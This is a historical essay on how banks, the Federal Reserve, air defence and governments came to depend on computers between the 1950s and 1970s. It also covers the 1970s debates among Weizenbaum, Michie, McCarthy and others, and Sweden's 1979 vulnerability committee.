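A rough calculation makes the shortage of bookkeepers look less absolute. After the war, according to Spicer, the bank was gaining 23,000 cheque accounts a month. At 245 accounts an hour, a bookkeeper could handle 1,960 in an eight-hour day. If every account needed attention every day, the bank needed about twelve more bookkeepers a month, or 140 a year, besides replacements for those who left. ERMA eventually replaced 2,500 bookkeepers, most of them women, according to Pantelidou's *ERMA*. Adding 140 people a year to a staff of that size is growth of less than 6 per cent. The estimate leaves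 out sorting and other clerical work, and high turnover would have made hiring much harder. Still, a large employer in a fast-growing state could probably have found the people if it had paid enough.

Beise seems to have at least partly agreed, since he also complained about "ever-increasing wages". He estimated that ERMA saved 30 per cent of the cost of handling cheques, which implies that the old method cost about 43 per cent more. That was an excellent reason to buy a computer, but it doesn't suggest that the country's largest commercial bank would have collapsed without one.

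So Weizenbaum was probably right that the bank would have survived. But his remark to ben-Aaron that the computer had almost from the beginning been "a solution looking for a problem" fits Bank of America less well. The bank already had a problem when it began looking for a machine. It asked IBM and Burroughs, who weren't interested, and then turned to the Stanford Research Institute.

Decentralising would also have been an odd remedy, because the branches were already doing their own paperwork and dividing the bank into regions would not have reduced the number of cheques. If anything, ERMA made the bank more centralised by moving the work from hundreds of branches to a few regional centres. Other computers produced a monthly report for Beise that compared each branch's business with its number of employees.

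But Bank of America's case supports Weizenbaum's broader claim that computers strengthened whoever was already in charge. Pantelidou links the bank's crippling workload to its network of branches across California, at a time when no other bank had branches throughout its state. With ERMA, the bank could keep the network and head office could monitor it more closely.

The bank also chose to give up its fallback. When ERMA was new, the bookkeepers stayed in their jobs to check for mistakes, so the bank could have switched it off without much trouble. Then Beise decided that it was reliable and ended the monitoring. The bank now depended on ERMA, although the machine itself had not changed. This is the clearest case for Weizenbaum's view that institutions made computers indispensable, though Beise's decision was hardly "uncritical", because he had first tested the machine against people.

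### Could anyone still sort cheques by hand in 1970?

The Federal Reserve took a similar step for the whole country when it began to require magnetic ink in 1967, according to Federal Reserve History. The St. Louis Fed (1967) reported that it could process 60,000 cheques an hour if they had the ink. The others went through slower equipment at about 1,500 an hour, or people sorted them by hand, which took even longer.

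In the late 1960s, some cheques were still sorted by hand or on slow machines, but very few. The uncoded cheques handled this way made up only 2 per cent of the Federal Reserve's daily traffic, according to Time's *Who's Afraid of The Big Blank Check?*. If the hand sorters and slow machines could handle no more than that, they would have needed 50 working days to sort a single day's cheques. Running them around the clock might have cut this to about 17 days, and there may have been spare machines in storage. Even so, the backlog would have grown almost as fast as if nobody had been sorting.

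It would also have spread quickly. The New York Fed cites a study that found that the average cheque passed through 2.6 banks, and that the Federal Reserve Banks received over half of the cheques that banks sent on for collection in 1967.

Some of the manual fallback had survived, however. The characters in magnetic ink were stylised Arabic numerals, so both people and machines could read them. At Bank of America, ERMA produced a daily report of the balance in every account, and if the branches had this on paper, their clerks would at least have had balances to start from. The banks lacked trained staff and the machines those staff had used, but they could have replaced both, given time.

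In the case of cheques, Darrach was right about breakdown if he meant every computer stopping without warning, but he was wrong to call the dependence on computers irreversible.

### Government records and air defence

"The big government bureaucracies" are also on Darrach's list. Many of them could have gone back to punched-card machines rather than pen and ink. Before the Census Bureau acquired a UNIVAC I, an early commercial computer, in 1951, government and industry got stacks of reports from what Weizenbaum calls "tab rooms", enormous rooms full of noisy machines that punched and sorted cards and printed the information as tables. A machine could perform only one operation on a deck at a time. To sort by a second criterion, an operator had to reset the machine by hand and run all the cards through again.

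An agency that lost its computers in 1970 could in principle have gone back to tabulating machines. This would have been a much smaller step than going back to ledgers, because punched cards were still in common use. But the agency would also have needed the old machines, people who could run them, and rules simple enough to apply one pass of the cards at a time. The time it had to switch would have depended on its work. A census office can publish its tables a year late, but an office that pays pensions has a few weeks at most before people go hungry.

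In air defence, a delay of even a few minutes can be too long. In 1947, the engineer J. W. Forrester wrote a memorandum for the US Navy on using digital computers as automatic combat information centres. He later said that probably fewer than five military officers would then have accepted that a machine might analyse incoming information, assign weapons, issue orders and coordinate with neighbouring areas. Over the next decade, aircraft became so fast that a human organisation, in his words, "simply was not able to cope with the pace of modern air warfare". This led to SAGE (Semi-Automatic Ground Environment), a computerised air defence system that covered an area comparable to a continent.

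When a slow fallback delays cheques, people can work through the backlog later, but an order to intercept a bomber is useless once the bomber has arrived. Even if the air force had kept its old plotting teams in practice, it could have returned to the old method only against an enemy with old aircraft. The Americans could decide for themselves what level of bank service or what kind of car was acceptable, but they could no longer decide how well air defence had to work. This gives Minsky's point about rivals some support that he did not supply in *Life*.

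Weizenbaum thought that the air force's difficulties might instead have led people to invent new organisations with more important missions, such as finding ways for peoples with different interests to live together. But the air force could not have made that choice, and neither could the United States alone. He is more persuasive on the arms race that followed. Once the Americans had SAGE, he says, they had to assume that the Soviet Union would have something like it, so they designed weapons that could get past their own defences. Then they had to assume that the Soviet Union had those weapons too, and the cycle continued up to missiles with several warheads and missiles to shoot down missiles. If he is right, using computers helped create the speed that made them indispensable.

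Darrach placed military dependence on computers in the future, when they would plan strategy and tactics. That was fair for strategy, but the United States was already using computers to fight. *The Closed World* opens in 1968 at a command centre in Thailand, then the largest building in Southeast Asia, where IBM computers processed data from thousands of sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the supply route into South Vietnam. The air force could not have run this operation, called Igloo White, without computers. But the United States could have survived without Igloo White, whereas it might not have survived a failure of its air defences during a nuclear attack.

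For the other entries on Darrach's list, it also matters whether the computer does the central job or a supporting one. If a telephone company's computers connect the calls, calls stop when the computers do. If they only print the bills, customers can still talk, but the company has trouble collecting revenue. An airline that loses its reservations can still fly, perhaps with half-empty planes or too many passengers at the gate. A power company might lose its billing, its planning or its control of the grid. Darrach treats all of these as complete breakdown. Some of them may have been, but the fact that these industries used computers is not enough to show it.

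### Printing, writing and the alphabet

Even if Weizenbaum is right that institutions made computers indispensable, this was not necessarily a mistake. In The Technium's *The Machine That Made Us*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly replaced "computer" with "printing" in Weizenbaum's passage about indispensability, and the passage still made sense. Society did not need printing to survive either, until it embraced printing and took a form that could not do without it. Kelly says he could have done the same with "writing" or "the alphabet". People lost something each time, including much of their oral culture, but he believes they came out better. That a technology is pervasive, indispensable and irreversible is therefore not enough reason to worry about it, and given the record of printing and writing, Kelly thinks it is a reason to celebrate.

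Kelly is right that dependence is not a harm in itself, and the tautology can't show otherwise. His reasons for celebrating dependence are weaker. He judges writing as a literate person in a society that writing shaped, so his approval is unsurprising. He also picks successes as his examples, but people can come to depend on things that make them worse off and find those just as hard to give up.

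Kelly also worked from a shortened text, because he copied the passage from Carr, who had left out three sentences from the middle. In them, Weizenbaum says that the banks and exchanges would not have collapsed without computers, that they could not have developed as they did without them, and that there might be chaos if all computers vanished. The first of these sentences shows that Weizenbaum is mainly attacking managers' excuse that they had no choice. He replies that they had choices and didn't look at them. Without that sentence, the passage looks like a general lament about dependence. A defender of printing could accept Weizenbaum's argument and still think that printing was a good choice.

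Weizenbaum would not have been surprised that the substitution works. In the same chapter, he says that the clock changed how people understood time and left them with a poorer version of reality, and that printing transformed the lives of millions who never read a book. But he adds that the clock took centuries to have its full effect, while modern tools have a greater impact in far less time. Slow change gives people more time to discover what they are losing and to keep some of it.

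The 1972 essay contains a better reply. Weizenbaum recalls that his father used to settle arguments by saying "it is written". Weizenbaum could then read what was written, imagine the person who wrote it, and disagree. He thought nobody could do this with the giant systems in the Pentagon, because so many people had patched them together that they had no real author. This doesn't apply to all computers, since ERMA followed bookkeeping rules that any bank clerk could have explained. But where it does apply, people depend on something they cannot check, whereas they can usually check a printed book.

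Another difference, which Weizenbaum doesn't mention, is that people could still read library books tomorrow if every printing press stopped tonight, but if every computer stopped, most of what they stored would be out of reach until somebody restarted them. Electricity, which Kelly leaves out, would have been a harder comparison for Weizenbaum. A power failure also takes effect at once, and people built their homes and factories around electricity by choice, yet few would say they should have refused it.

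## How did computer scientists receive these claims in the 1970s?

Several leading computer scientists worried publicly in the 1970s about what their work might do to society. Their main concerns were machines that nobody could understand or control, and governments that might misuse them. They said much less about whether a bank or a city could manage with its computers switched off. Donald Michie raised the subject briefly in *Nature* in 1973, and the reviewers of Joseph Weizenbaum's book encountered his argument about indispensable computers in 1976.

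In August 1970, three months before Darrach's article appeared in *Life*, Michie was already talking to the Rockefeller Foundation, an American charity, about a meeting on the social responsibility of people who worked on machine intelligence, his term for artificial intelligence. Powell (2023) recounts this meeting in *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents*, using archives in London and New York.

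### Ten men at Lake Como

The meeting took place from 11 to 15 June 1972 at Villa Serbelloni, the foundation's conference centre on Lake Como in Italy. Five of the ten official participants were academics: Michie, John McCarthy, Cordell Green of Stanford, Peter Landin of Queen Mary College in London and John Alan Robinson of Syracuse University. Peter Will came from IBM, Takayasu Ito from Mitsubishi Electric, and Daniel Bobrow and Robert Taylor from Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. Taylor had also spent five years at the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency. The only participant from outside the field was Lord Balfour of Burleigh, director of the Bank of Scotland, whom Michie invited as a "lay assessor" because of his personal interest in the subject. Michie also invited Seymour Papert, who had joined Minsky's warning in *Life*, but Papert could not come.

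William Olson, who ran the villa, thought the group badly needed "social anthropologists, political scientists, and philosophers". The group also had nobody whose job was to keep a telephone network or power grid running, though Balfour could presumably have found out what the Bank of Scotland would do without its computers.

The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden wrote in 2016 that McCarthy refused to join the group because he thought it too soon to speculate. Powell corrects this, citing the foundation's papers, which show him as an expert speaker. But she also quotes McCarthy as saying that it was "too early to speculate", and cites the same page of Boden's book for the remark. If Boden was wrong about whether he went, we should be a little careful with her account of what he said. Powell also makes a small mistake in placing McCarthy at MIT. He was at Stanford, and *The First Ten Years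 of Artificial Intelligence Research at Stanford* (Earnest, 1973) names him as the principal investigator of the artificial intelligence project there.

Most of the papers Michie chose for the meeting came from friends and colleagues, and two did not mention social effects. He left out Wiener's 1960 article on the off switch but included Weizenbaum's 1972 essay, which discussed dependence. He also relied heavily on a paper by Richard Gregory, a psychologist who had worked with him at Edinburgh. Gregory argued that important effects often have origins that nobody notices at the time. His example was the horse-drawn bus, which led people to build poor housing in valleys that were hard to drain, making the residents ill.

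Green's outline of the topics survives among Michie's papers. The group feared that people would lose freedom as machines took over decisions, and lose control of systems too complex to understand. Networks that ran cities by themselves might disregard human values. Computers might help "political megalomaniacs", or give a democracy better ways to watch, persuade and coerce its own citizens. The group also feared "international cut-throat competition in machine intelligence".

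Some of this had appeared in *Life*, where Minsky and his colleagues warned about computers too complex for anyone to monitor. The cut-throat competition also resembles Minsky's worry about the Russians. But none of the risks Powell reports matches Darrach's own claim about breakdown. In all of them, the computers keep working, and the harm comes from what they do or from the people who control them.

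The proposed countermeasures were consistent with that view. Green suggested "state monitoring and control of access to large database systems" to guard against megalomaniacs. The group also wanted research on programs that could understand other programs, to reduce the risk of losing control. This research could help with Wiener's problem, because people who understand what a machine is doing are more likely to know when to stop it, but it would not help them do the machine's work afterwards.

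Green proposed that governments identify "critical links in society at which monitoring could be exercised". The group wanted these links listed so that somebody could watch for misuse, but a government with such a list would also have known where it most needed a fallback.

### Why the group thought it could wait

At the end, the participants signed a joint conclusion that computing and automation were already having "a wide range of increasingly important social consequences". But they did not call for action, because they thought machine intelligence needed more time before it was "developed to any significant degree".

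Powell finds it disingenuous to claim that it was too early, since the group had spent several days speculating. Michie handed out a questionnaire on the first and last days, asking when machines would match adult human intelligence and whether there was a significant risk of an ultimate "take-over". Powell attributes the delay partly to threats to the researchers' funding and partly to their faith in what artificial intelligence would later be able to do.

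The threat to funding came from James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician who was reviewing the field for the British government's Science Research Council. In the report he submitted in 1972, he recommended moving money away from building robots and was especially critical of Michie's research. In April 1971, Michie had described a meeting entirely about threats, such as unemployment, military dangers and damage to people's image of themselves. By June 1972, "responsibility" had been changed to "implications" in its title, and the participants were to consider benefits too. They came up with many, including computer aids for artists and an "overwhelming" contribution to science.

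In July 1973, Michie, McCarthy and Gregory defended artificial intelligence research against Lighthill in a debate that the BBC filmed in London. Researchers at a conference in Stanford the following month had five chances to watch the tape, according to the newsletter of the Association for Computing Machinery's artificial intelligence group (SIGART, 1973).

Still, Powell infers the effect on the meeting mainly from timing. She cites no letter in which Michie says he added the benefits to protect his grant, and she acknowledges that her two explanations need more research. Michie's later behaviour also suggests he wanted more than good publicity. He asked for £4,000 for a two-year study, and tried to arrange a second meeting, on the Greek island of Spetsai, in 1974, 1975 and 1976. He invited a historian and the Labour politician Shirley Williams. Balfour warned him that there "seemed rather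 little support" from the others who had attended the Italian meeting, and the second meeting never took place. For most of the group, lack of interest may explain as much as fear for their grants.

McCarthy is the best example of faith in the technology. In the speech he planned for Villa Serbelloni, he wrote that "with AI we will understand the consequences of alternate policies much better". If he was right, it made sense to wait, because people would later have better tools for the problem.

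This argument is reasonable for machines as clever as people, since nobody had built one and the people who eventually did might well know more about how to control it. But it doesn't address dependence well, because dependence was already growing around ordinary computers. While researchers waited for better tools, banks would keep losing people who could do the work by hand. Butler's imaginary author had made the same point about waiting a century earlier. McCarthy's remedy could add to the problem, since a government that relied on artificial intelligence to compare its policies would have one more system it could not easily switch off.

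### Michie's warning about cities

Michie published some of the group's ideas in February 1973. *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973) is mostly a technical survey for readers of *Nature*, but it ends with a short passage about the meeting.

The group had imagined a gradual development from the industrial control systems and information retrieval of the time to computer networks that ran a city's services on their own. Michie lists telephones, electricity distribution, sewage, traffic, police, banking, credit, insurance, schools and hospitals. He thought most of this would come about anyway, as people extended conventional computing and joined separate networks into "total systems". Later, the networks would probably gain the ability to plan and decide, using methods developed for robots in space and under the sea. City dwellers would then be in danger of "becoming dependent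 on systems which could no longer be fully understood or controlled".

Michie's passage is the closest to Darrach's that a participant published soon after the meeting. Both list telephones and electricity, and Michie also names sewage, hospitals and banks. But Darrach thought the dependence had already arrived by 1970, while Michie treated it as a future danger. Darrach's article is not among the 42 references in Michie's, so it would be a mistake to read Michie's passage as agreement or disagreement with *Life*.

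Michie's version is better thought out because it combines dependence with a loss of understanding. People can usually repair a system they understand and can switch off one they don't need, but the people in Michie's city can do neither. Bank of America depended on ERMA but could still understand it.

Joining the networks would also make them more dependent on one another, though Michie doesn't discuss this. A city with separate computers for its hospitals, traffic and sewage pumps might lose one and keep the others. If one system ran them all, a single fault could stop all three, and staff who might have helped at the hospital would be busy at the pumping station.

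Michie's countermeasures come from the meeting: procedures for auditing programs, research on programs that could understand programs or whole systems, and programs to teach the users of intelligent systems. Teaching is the most relevant to dependence, because it could help preserve manual skills if the lessons included how to run the pumps without the computer. But Michie seems to have had in mind people who would go on using the systems, and a teaching program would itself need a computer.

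In the article, Michie is more optimistic about factories. He hoped that intelligent machines would bring back the variety that mass production had destroyed, by letting factories make one-off goods as craftsmen had. Weizenbaum saw computerised variety very differently, as his example of the car makers shows. Michie's factories would also come to depend on computers, though their customers might gain more from this than another choice of trim.

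### What the takeover question measured

Michie also reported a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence. According to Powell, Michie used the same questionnaire as at Villa Serbelloni. Most respondents thought success in the field would enhance human intellectual and cultural life rather than cause it to atrophy. About half of those who answered a question about the risk of an ultimate "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines called the risk "negligible". Most of the rest called it "substantial", and a few called it "overwhelming".

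Darrach had reported much scepticism about autonomous computers, but about half of the people in or near the field who answered Michie's question took the risk seriously. Michie does not say how he chose the 67 or how many of them answered this question, so we can infer little from the result about computer scientists in general.

Answers to the takeover question show even less about whether respondents thought computers could be switched off. Someone who was certain that ERMA would never take over anything could tick "negligible" and still believe that Bank of America would be in serious trouble within days of losing it. Another respondent could expect machines to rule the world in fifty years, yet think that every bank in 1972 could go back to clerks if it had to.

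The word "takeover" is also ambiguous, because it could cover both active and passive loss of control. Passive loss is closer to dependence, but not the same as it.

Michie's question about atrophy is somewhat closer to the issue of disconnection, since a society that has lost skills is less able to manage without its computers. But he asked about intellectual and cultural life, and people might read more books and write better music even if nobody remembered how to sort cheques.

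To measure dependence, he would have had to ask about a particular institution and a particular length of time, for example how much of its normal work a telephone company could do after a week without computers. His respondents were probably the wrong people to answer that, since someone who ran a telephone exchange would have known more.

### Doubts about the forecasts

Computer scientists were more willing to doubt predictions like Minsky's that a machine would first reach average human intelligence between 1973 and 1978. The scale that Michie gave his colleagues at Villa Serbelloni in 1972 started at five years, or 1977, when most of Minsky's range would have passed.

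In 1973, the first year of Minsky's range, Firschein, Fischler and colleagues wrote more bluntly in *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* that machines were "still remote" from the complexity of human thought. Two of the four worked at the Stanford Research Institute, where Darrach had gone to see the robot.

The geneticist Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate who helped run an artificial intelligence project at Stanford, looked back further, to the early 1950s. In *Weizenbaum book*, Lederberg (1976) wrote that many researchers had predicted then that machines would soon beat chess masters, and might then be ready to take over much of senior management in industry and of command and control in the military. He called these prophecies "simply wrong" and thought people should have learned not to make forecasts when they had new tools but no real insight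 into the tasks. Darrach's 1970 article in *Life* had contained similar forecasts, though Lederberg doesn't mention the magazine.

These doubts weaken Minsky's argument about future computers, but not Darrach's claim about the ones that institutions were already using in 1970.

### A survey of products

Firschein and colleagues presented their study in August 1973 at the Stanford conference, which had more than 730 registered participants. They divided artificial intelligence into areas and imagined the products that might come out of each. Then they ran a Delphi study, a method that normally questions a panel of experts several times and shows them a summary of one another's answers between rounds. The experts, all from artificial intelligence, estimated when each product would exist as a prototype and when it would be on sale. They also judged how likely and how desirable its uses and consequences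 were.

Rob Kling, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, discussed the study in *Notes on the social impacts of artificial intelligence* (1973), which SIGART printed in its October newsletter. He welcomed it as the first comprehensive work of its kind but thought its methods had serious flaws.

His main complaint was that the experts had to judge some of the products and consequences without knowing who would use them. For "increased utility of data bases", for instance, they weren't told whose data it was or who would use it. Most people will call better information good without knowing who is getting it, and "greater opportunity for censorship" bad without knowing who might censor whom.

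Kling also doubted that the panel had the right expertise. Its members were sophisticated engineers and researchers, but judging social consequences takes training in sociology, politics and economics. He suggested adding a second panel of people with that training, and conceded that this would cost more and take longer.

Kling doesn't make the point, but his complaint applies even more strongly to dependence. The panel rated automatic diagnostic equipment and a computer model of a patient's body for use in intensive care as potentially very significant. We can't tell from either description whether a hospital would come to depend on the equipment. A hospital that used it to check decisions its doctors had already made could still safely switch it off five years later, but one that had cut its nursing staff because the same equipment was monitoring patients could not.

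SIGART also printed an account of a conference session on why researchers had paid so little attention to practical uses of artificial intelligence. Those present rejected the idea that such work would distract them from their main goals. They thought a more important obstacle was that nobody yet knew how to put a substantial body of knowledge into a form a program could use. This may help explain why the field said so little about dependence, since few institutions could have come to rely on artificial intelligence when so little of it was in use. They relied instead on payroll, bookkeeping and reservation software, which people outside the field had written.

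### Kling on who gains

Kling thought that artificial intelligence researchers fooled themselves by treating their work as separate from the rest of computing. They discussed an automated courtroom judge and ignored the products likely to appear within ten or twenty years. He expected those products to affect society much as other computers did. Expensive systems would go first to organisations that already had money and power, such as large companies, the police and the armed forces, and would increase their advantage.

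He gave the example of a computer system for finding legal precedents. It could have helped a lawyer in a small town with no law library nearby, but it cost about $50,000 a year, so only large firms could afford it.

He also emphasised the difference between what a computer makes possible and what an organisation does with it. The FBI's national computer files recorded arrests but not how the cases ended, though adding this would have been technically easy. This supports Weizenbaum's view that institutions make choices about computers and then present the results as technical facts.

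Kling came closest to the question of disconnection when he discussed databases. He thought they would give government departments more power over individual citizens, and that such shifts might be "substantial and difficult to reverse". This difficulty differs from the one in Weizenbaum's tautology. A department might be able to go back to card files and still refuse because it would lose power over the people in them, and the citizens who would gain from switching the database off do not control it.

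He dismissed his colleagues' occasional attention to "social impacts" as a ritual that let them appear responsible, and wrote that it was in their interest to find the effects of their work mostly benign. This criticism is too harsh on the Serbelloni group, who produced a long and fairly alarming list of risks, but it describes their signed conclusion rather well.

Kling had evidently come across the literature on dependence. His references include "The Machine Stops", though he lists it under H. G. Wells instead of E. M. Forster.

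### The quarrel over Weizenbaum's book

Weizenbaum's *Computer Power and Human Reason* drew much angrier reactions in 1976. McCarthy, Lederberg and Bruce Buchanan, all at Stanford, reviewed it, and the university's artificial intelligence laboratory issued their reviews together that November, according to the catalogue entry for *Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory technical reports* (1976). Benjamin Kuipers, at MIT, also wrote about the book, and Michie reviewed it in Britain.

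McCarthy found five main points in the book, which Weizenbaum (1976), in *A Response to John McCarthy*, lists and answers in turn:

- Computers cannot be made to reason as powerfully as humans.
- There are tasks that computers should not be programmed to do.
- Science has led people to a wrong view of the world and of life.
- Science is not the sole or even the main source of knowledge.
- Certain people and institutions are bad.

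None of the main points McCarthy listed is about institutions making computers indispensable, though he may still have discussed that argument elsewhere in his review. Weizenbaum objected to most of the list but did not complain that this argument was missing. He said the book's main point, if it had one, was that no single way of seeing the world is enough to understand it.

McCarthy answered two days later with *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate* (1976). He asked Weizenbaum to address eight further issues and proposed five questions for a public debate, including whether science had become a slow poison, whether some research was obscene, and whether compulsive programmers really existed. Dependence was not among them either. But McCarthy had certainly read the chapter that contains the argument, because one of his questions was about Weizenbaum's theory of clocks. He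 asked whether programmers didn't eat more spontaneously than people had before clocks were invented.

In the same document, McCarthy objected to Weizenbaum's claim that people could instead choose safe cars, decent television, decent housing for everyone and good public transport. He said the claim assumed a great deal about technology, economics, social justice and taste, and about what governments may legitimately do. Although he was not discussing Weizenbaum's view of computers, his objection bears directly on it.

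Whenever Weizenbaum says that an institution chose to need computers, he has to show that it had an acceptable alternative. Bank of America probably had one, but the car makers are a harder case. If the alternative was more buses and trains, governments and passengers would have had to choose it too.

Weizenbaum came closest to his book's argument when he denied wanting a return to primitive life. History "cannot be reversed", he wrote, but people should recognise "the costs associated with our current commitment to technology" and look for ways to reduce them. This is milder than what he had said in the book, that introducing computers might be an irreversible commitment. Even if a society cannot go back to 1950, it can still decide which computers it wants to be able to do without.

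Much of the exchange was about politics. In a draft of his review, McCarthy had said that the book owed something to the new left, the radical movement of the 1960s. Weizenbaum compared this to calling people "pinko" or "commie". McCarthy agreed to cut the sentence unless he could put it more clearly, but he insisted on defending the Defense Department, which Weizenbaum had called bad on the whole. McCarthy recognised that people exchanging polemics concentrate on each other's verbal slips, and Weizenbaum wrote that the two of them talked past one another.

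McCarthy and Weizenbaum also argued about what scientists should be allowed to study. McCarthy feared that the technology assessment movement, which wanted to examine the effects of new technologies, was trying to gain the power to approve scientific work. Weizenbaum thought that some projects, such as computer psychotherapists, should not be built. This argument hardly affects dependence, because a ban on computer psychotherapists would not have made a bank less dependent on the computers it already used.

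### Responsibility and the power to override

Other reviewers were calmer. Kuipers (1976), in *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book*, tried to separate the book's good points from what he called its "harsh and sometimes shrill accusations". He noted that computers can act unexpectedly much more than other machines can. He argued that "a human is responsible for any act of a machine" until somebody knows what it would mean for a computer to take responsibility.

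Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, thought that programs were more dangerous in the hands of poor managers. He drew from the book the standard that a competent manager understands why a program makes its decisions and keeps "an ability and willingness to override the programs". Programmers can help by writing programs that explain their reasoning and answer questions about their assumptions.

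Buchanan's standard is a good test for a doctor with a diagnostic program, because if she distrusts its answer, she can examine the patient and reach her own. A bank would find the standard harder to meet. The manager of the hypothetical bank that has kept five of its 25 operators may understand the computer thoroughly and have full authority over it, and he can correct individual balances. But if he decides that the whole system is unreliable and switches it off, his staff can do only a fifth of its work. To meet the standard for the system as a whole, the bank would have had to keep far more people than it needed on an ordinary day.

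Buchanan also objected to Weizenbaum's advice to give up projects with "irreversible and not entirely foreseeable side effects". He argued that almost any interesting research on energy, communication or transport would have side effects that nobody could foresee. That is true, but Weizenbaum's condition was also that the side effects be irreversible, which Buchanan's objection doesn't address. An unforeseen side effect matters much less if people can undo it, and Buchanan doesn't say how they might make sure they can.

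He preferred Wiener's approach of leaving to people the things that are theirs and to the computer the things that are the computer's. This is sensible advice about who should make decisions, but almost any division of labour would give cheque clearing to the computer, and that was among the work banks could least easily take back.

Lederberg wrote that Weizenbaum saw "over-dependence upon computers" as both a symptom and a cause of the world's troubles, but did not examine how institutions came to depend on computers or whether they could stop. His most relevant objection was that Weizenbaum explained social changes too simply as the result of inventions. He noted that the mechanical cotton picker was not the only cause of black Americans' migration to the cities.

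In his revised *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, Lederberg also warned against "lazy delegation to machines" of moral decisions. Weizenbaum (1976) told Buchanan in September that his comments seemed to have partly prompted Lederberg's revisions, but that McCarthy was disinclined to change his own review. In both versions, Lederberg argued that people should treat each large program as an experiment that only experience can validate, rather than trust it merely because they trust its designers.

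Bank of America had run an experiment of this kind while its bookkeepers were still checking ERMA's work. Lederberg does not say how long an institution should keep its old staff after the results look good. The institution is most likely to let them go at that point, because good results make keeping them look like a waste of money.

The argument about indispensable computers was also easy to miss. Weizenbaum had put it in the first chapter, which Buchanan called a readable introduction, but Buchanan told readers that the best material was in the last chapter. Lederberg recommended reading the book from back to front. The reviewers worked in artificial intelligence, where Weizenbaum had attacked their colleagues by name, and they had less reason to be angry about a remark on how banks had bought computers in the 1950s.

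Michie had warned about dependent cities only three years before, so one might have expected him to notice it. But in the part of his review that Powell quotes, he wrote that scientists who shared his belief in reason and technology would "react against Weizenbaum's demagogy". Powell points out that the two men had more in common than this suggests, including a worry about programs nobody could understand. Michie's solution was more research, so that some programs could help people understand others, while Weizenbaum wanted people to ask first whether they needed the program.

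## What did governments and professional bodies find when they studied the question?

Weizenbaum's reviewers, writing in 1976, said little about whether an institution could carry on without its computers. In 1977 the Swedish government appointed a committee to find out how vulnerable computers had made the country. The committee reported in 1979 that Sweden was too vulnerable and had hardly any way to return to working by hand. Darrach had made a similar claim in *Life*. American computing specialists who considered the same problem were much less worried about the United States.

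### A committee under the defence minister

In May 1977, Sweden's defence minister, Krönmark, chose the seven members of Sårbarhetskommittén (the "vulnerability committee"), which they shortened to SARK. He asked them to cover both private and public computers, and threats in both peacetime and war. They published their conclusions in *ADB och samhällets sårbarhet* ("Data processing and the vulnerability of society") in 1979.

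Krönmark had already said in his instructions to the committee that many activities depended entirely on working computers. He added that people in several fields could return to manual systems only with great difficulty and expense, and that the chances of doing so kept shrinking. When the committee later said much the same, it was partly repeating what the minister had told it.

The committee did consult the relevant organisations. Some 25 contributed through interviews or presentations, including Volvo, the bank Handelsbanken, the national police board and several computer suppliers. After an interim report in June 1978, about sixty public bodies, companies and associations sent comments, including the state railways, the telephone authority and the state power board. An overwhelming majority accepted the committee's general conclusions. Michie's poll had included no one from organisations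 like these. But the committee relied on what the organisations told it and didn't test what would happen if they switched a system off. It also withheld details that might help an attacker, so outsiders could not check all of its reasoning.

### What made a computer a weak point

The committee called a part of society highly vulnerable only if disrupting it would have serious consequences for the country and an attacker could do so at a reasonable cost. Dependence concerns only the first condition, so a hospital could depend entirely on a computer and still not be highly vulnerable if the computer is well guarded.

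Some of the dangers came from outside, such as crime, political pressure, war and accidents, and others came from how people had set up their computers. In the second group, the committee gave most weight to concentration, reliance on foreign suppliers and on a few key employees, and the contents of certain registers.

According to Krönmark's instructions, an estimated 80 per cent of Swedish data processing took place in the big cities, and a single service bureau, a firm that processed other people's data on its computers, might serve tens of thousands of companies. Because the central systems exchanged data, an attack on one could also affect others. The committee recognised that large centres are easier to guard than small ones, but argued that they needed so much guarding because data processing was so concentrated, and that very strict security might be hard to reconcile with democracy.

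Because Sweden relied on foreign suppliers, it risked losing the use of its computers against its will. In 1976 the six largest American manufacturers had over 80 per cent of the world computer market. Sweden no longer made general-purpose computers, and it even imported ribbons for its printers. If a war or blockade had stopped the trade, Sweden's spare parts and repair staff could have kept the computers running at their usual level for only a short time. The machines would presumably have failed one by one, so their owners would have had some warning but no control over when each one stopped.

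Sensitive registers raise the opposite problem, because a government may want to disconnect them quickly and for good. Sårbarhetskommittén pointed out that an occupying army could use population registers to find and control people, especially if the records included the map coordinates of their homes, so it wanted plans for removing or destroying such registers before an enemy arrived. The French data protection law went further and let the supervisory authority order the destruction of computer records in extraordinary circumstances, such as the risk of a coup. An agency that cannot work without its register would find such an order hard to carry out, even if everyone agreed it was necessary.

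### Petrol bombs, strikes and mistakes

By the time the committee reported, people had attacked computer centres for political reasons. In Italy, a group that called itself a communist fighting unit attacked public and private centres at least ten times. On 26 May 1976 it broke into a local tax office and threw petrol bombs, destroying eight terminals. The group said computers were instruments of the capitalist system. Italy passed special criminal provisions on such attacks in 1978. The damage at the tax office was small, and the committee doesn't say whether the office had to stop work. The attacks show that some people wanted to disconnect other people's computers by force, but they don't show that this could bring down an institution.

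Two people stole 540 magnetic tapes and 48 disk packs from the British company Imperial Chemical Industries and demanded £275,000. They had access to both the originals and the backup copies, and took both. The company estimated that reconstructing the system without the tapes and disks would take six person-years. Its computers were undamaged but of little use for work that needed the stolen data.

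Staff could also stop a computer by striking or leaving. In the autumn of 1977, computer staff in the Swedish insurance industry went on strike for ten days. The strikers did not seem especially determined, and the employers had plenty of time to prepare, but one insurer still had considerable trouble restarting. Sårbarhetskommittén interviewed some of the largest computer users in Sweden and asked how they would manage if key computer staff left. Nearly all thought they could manage without two people, but some expected stoppages if they lost six. Most expected serious difficulties or a complete halt if they lost twelve.

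None of them had a proper plan for a strike. Most thought they could do little short of strike-breaking, while others thought they didn't need a plan because employers would respond with a lockout. A lockout might end the dispute in the employers' favour, but the insurance records would still go unprocessed.

The committee reported that errors and omissions had so far been the greatest threat to computer security, judged by their cost. IBM's *Data Security* (1975) describes a Swedish study of unintentional threats at nine computer installations. The study collected about 800 forms describing such threats, many of which covered the same threat with different causes. A Swedish government study of nine centres, which the committee quotes, found that most problems arose because simple routines did not work as people expected. The operators often knew about these problems and put up with them,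 but their managers did not know about them.

### Few could go back to paper

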